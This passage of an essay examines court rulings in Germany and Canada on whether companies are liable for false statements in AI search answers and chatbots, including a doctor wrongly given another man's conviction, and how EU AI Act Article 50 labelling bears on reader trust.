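Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the reader. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands. The answers presented cheaper "scent twins" as alternatives and linked to their sellers, according to *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote imitations.

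The court disagreed, holding that a reasonably observant user would see the answers as a way of presenting search results and would know that Google does not sell perfume. The answers reflected the ordinary results below them, and every statement linked to the result it came from.

SKW Schwarz argues that the two decisions don't necessarily conflict, and the difference in legal questions supports this. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand to market its own goods or services. A reader could think Google wrote the sentence about perfume without thinking Google was advertising anything.

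The Berlin answers largely stayed within their sources, while the Munich ones added to them. Readers can't tell from the results page which kind of overview they have, because both are fluent text with links. They would have to open the sources to find out, and the Munich judges thought readers had no reason to do that.

### A doctor given another man's conviction

The second ruling against Google concerned its chatbot-style AI Mode. On 28 August 2026, a doctor who had until recently been head physician at a university hospital learned from a colleague what appeared when someone searched for his name and the German word for suspension from work. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer said that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and settled with his employer for a six-figure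 sum.

None of it was true of him. The AI had apparently attached his name to the story of another former senior member of staff at the same hospital. The newspaper articles it linked to did not name him.

The claimant wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer on 15 September also failed. According to a German lawyer's account, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order on 24 September forbidding three versions of the text.

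The Aachen judges followed the reasoning from Munich. Google provided the AI search, so it was responsible for the answers, which were new statements and not a display of other people's pages. Google also knew about the error, because the doctor had reported it twice. The reasons Pfitzer describes do not depend on whether Google displayed a warning. His account, published on 15 October, mentions no appeal.

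The judges said Google could easily have checked the statements, because putting the doctor's objections to its own AI would have shown that they were false. It was odd to place so much confidence in the system that had made the mistake. An AI that gives way whenever someone objects will also withdraw true statements that a person would like to hide. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have been a better check, since they didn't contain the doctor's name.

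### The customer who believed the chatbot

The German claimants were people and companies that AI had described falsely. They did not have to show that any particular reader had believed the false description. The customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, had acted on an answer from the airline's chatbot.

Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline then refused to pay it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (Schneier on Security, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website, even though, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, another page gave the correct rule.

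A careful customer could have found the truth on that other page, just as a careful reader could have found it through Google's links. Air Canada was asking for what automation researchers call component-specific trust, meaning a separate judgment of each part of the website, but it had given Moffatt no information about the parts. The tribunal let Moffatt treat the website as a unit because it saw no reason why a customer should have known that one part was accurate and another was not.

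Air Canada sets its own fares and refund rules, so a customer has good reason to expect its website to describe them correctly. Google has no such authority over a publisher's business practices or a doctor's past. Even if a reader is right to treat an AI overview as Google's statement, they may have less reason to believe it than an airline's statement about its own discounts.

Courts have been less forgiving when the user is a professional. Blanchard and colleagues note that several courts have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations, holding the lawyers responsible for not checking them. Clients and judges are entitled to rely on a lawyer's filing, much as Moffatt was entitled to rely on the website.

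### Whether a louder warning would help the company

Google's usual note that AI responses may include mistakes plays no part in the Munich judges' reasons, so they did not decide what difference a clear warning would make. They did remark that nothing in the overview hinted at unreliability, so a prominent warning at the top of each answer might seem to help Google. The overviews in the case carried the heading "Overview with AI" (in German), and a three-dot menu led to more information about the source.

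The rest of the judges' reasoning suggests that a general warning would make little difference. The AI would still have composed the text, added claims that were not in the sources and worked under Google's control. The judges also held that a speaker normally remains responsible for a statement that readers could disprove with further research. A warning to do that research would leave the false statement on the page.

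There is a practical reason not to excuse a company just because it gave a warning. The medical students' trial and other studies suggest that general warnings change behaviour little or unreliably. If a warning excused the company and readers carried on as before, the company would have less reason to prevent errors, and more of the harm would fall on readers and the people described in the answers.

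Liability at least gives the company a reason to improve the answers. Schneier on Security makes this argument and calls liability one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. But it works best against errors that someone notices and has reason to contest. The publisher and the doctor had reputations to defend, and Moffatt had lost money. A reader who learns the wrong name for a river in North Carolina may never find out and has almost nothing to claim. Lawsuits are likely to reduce some kinds of error much more than others, so readers could infer little about the accuracy of other answers from a fall in false accusations.

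### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

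The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the software-readable marks the article requires. The delay would make little difference to people reading a results page, because they can't see the marks.

The Munich judges decided the publisher's case under ordinary German law on reputation, not the AI Act. They said the Act, so far as it already applied, left people's existing rights in place and added only the option of complaining to the supervising authority. They did borrow the Act's term "provider" to describe Google's role.

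Article 50 deals with where a text comes from, but the Munich case shows that knowing this does little to help readers judge whether the text is right. Later searches for the publisher produced a corrected AI Overview, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. A label disclosing AI authorship would have been true of both the false overview and the corrected one. It could have corrected a reader's belief that a journalist had investigated the publisher, but readers could not have used it to tell which version to believe.

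The Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to state the system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use. Those instructions are for the organisation that uses the system. Summarising general web searches is not on the high-risk list.

A more useful signal could come from the comparison that the Munich judges thought Google could make. Software could check whether the cited pages name the person or business that an answer accuses. Neither the first page cited against the publisher nor the articles cited against the doctor did. The check would also flag some true statements, because German newspapers often leave out the names of people accused of crimes. But a notice that reads "None of the linked pages names this person" would give readers a specific reason to doubt the answer, and Google a reason not to display it.
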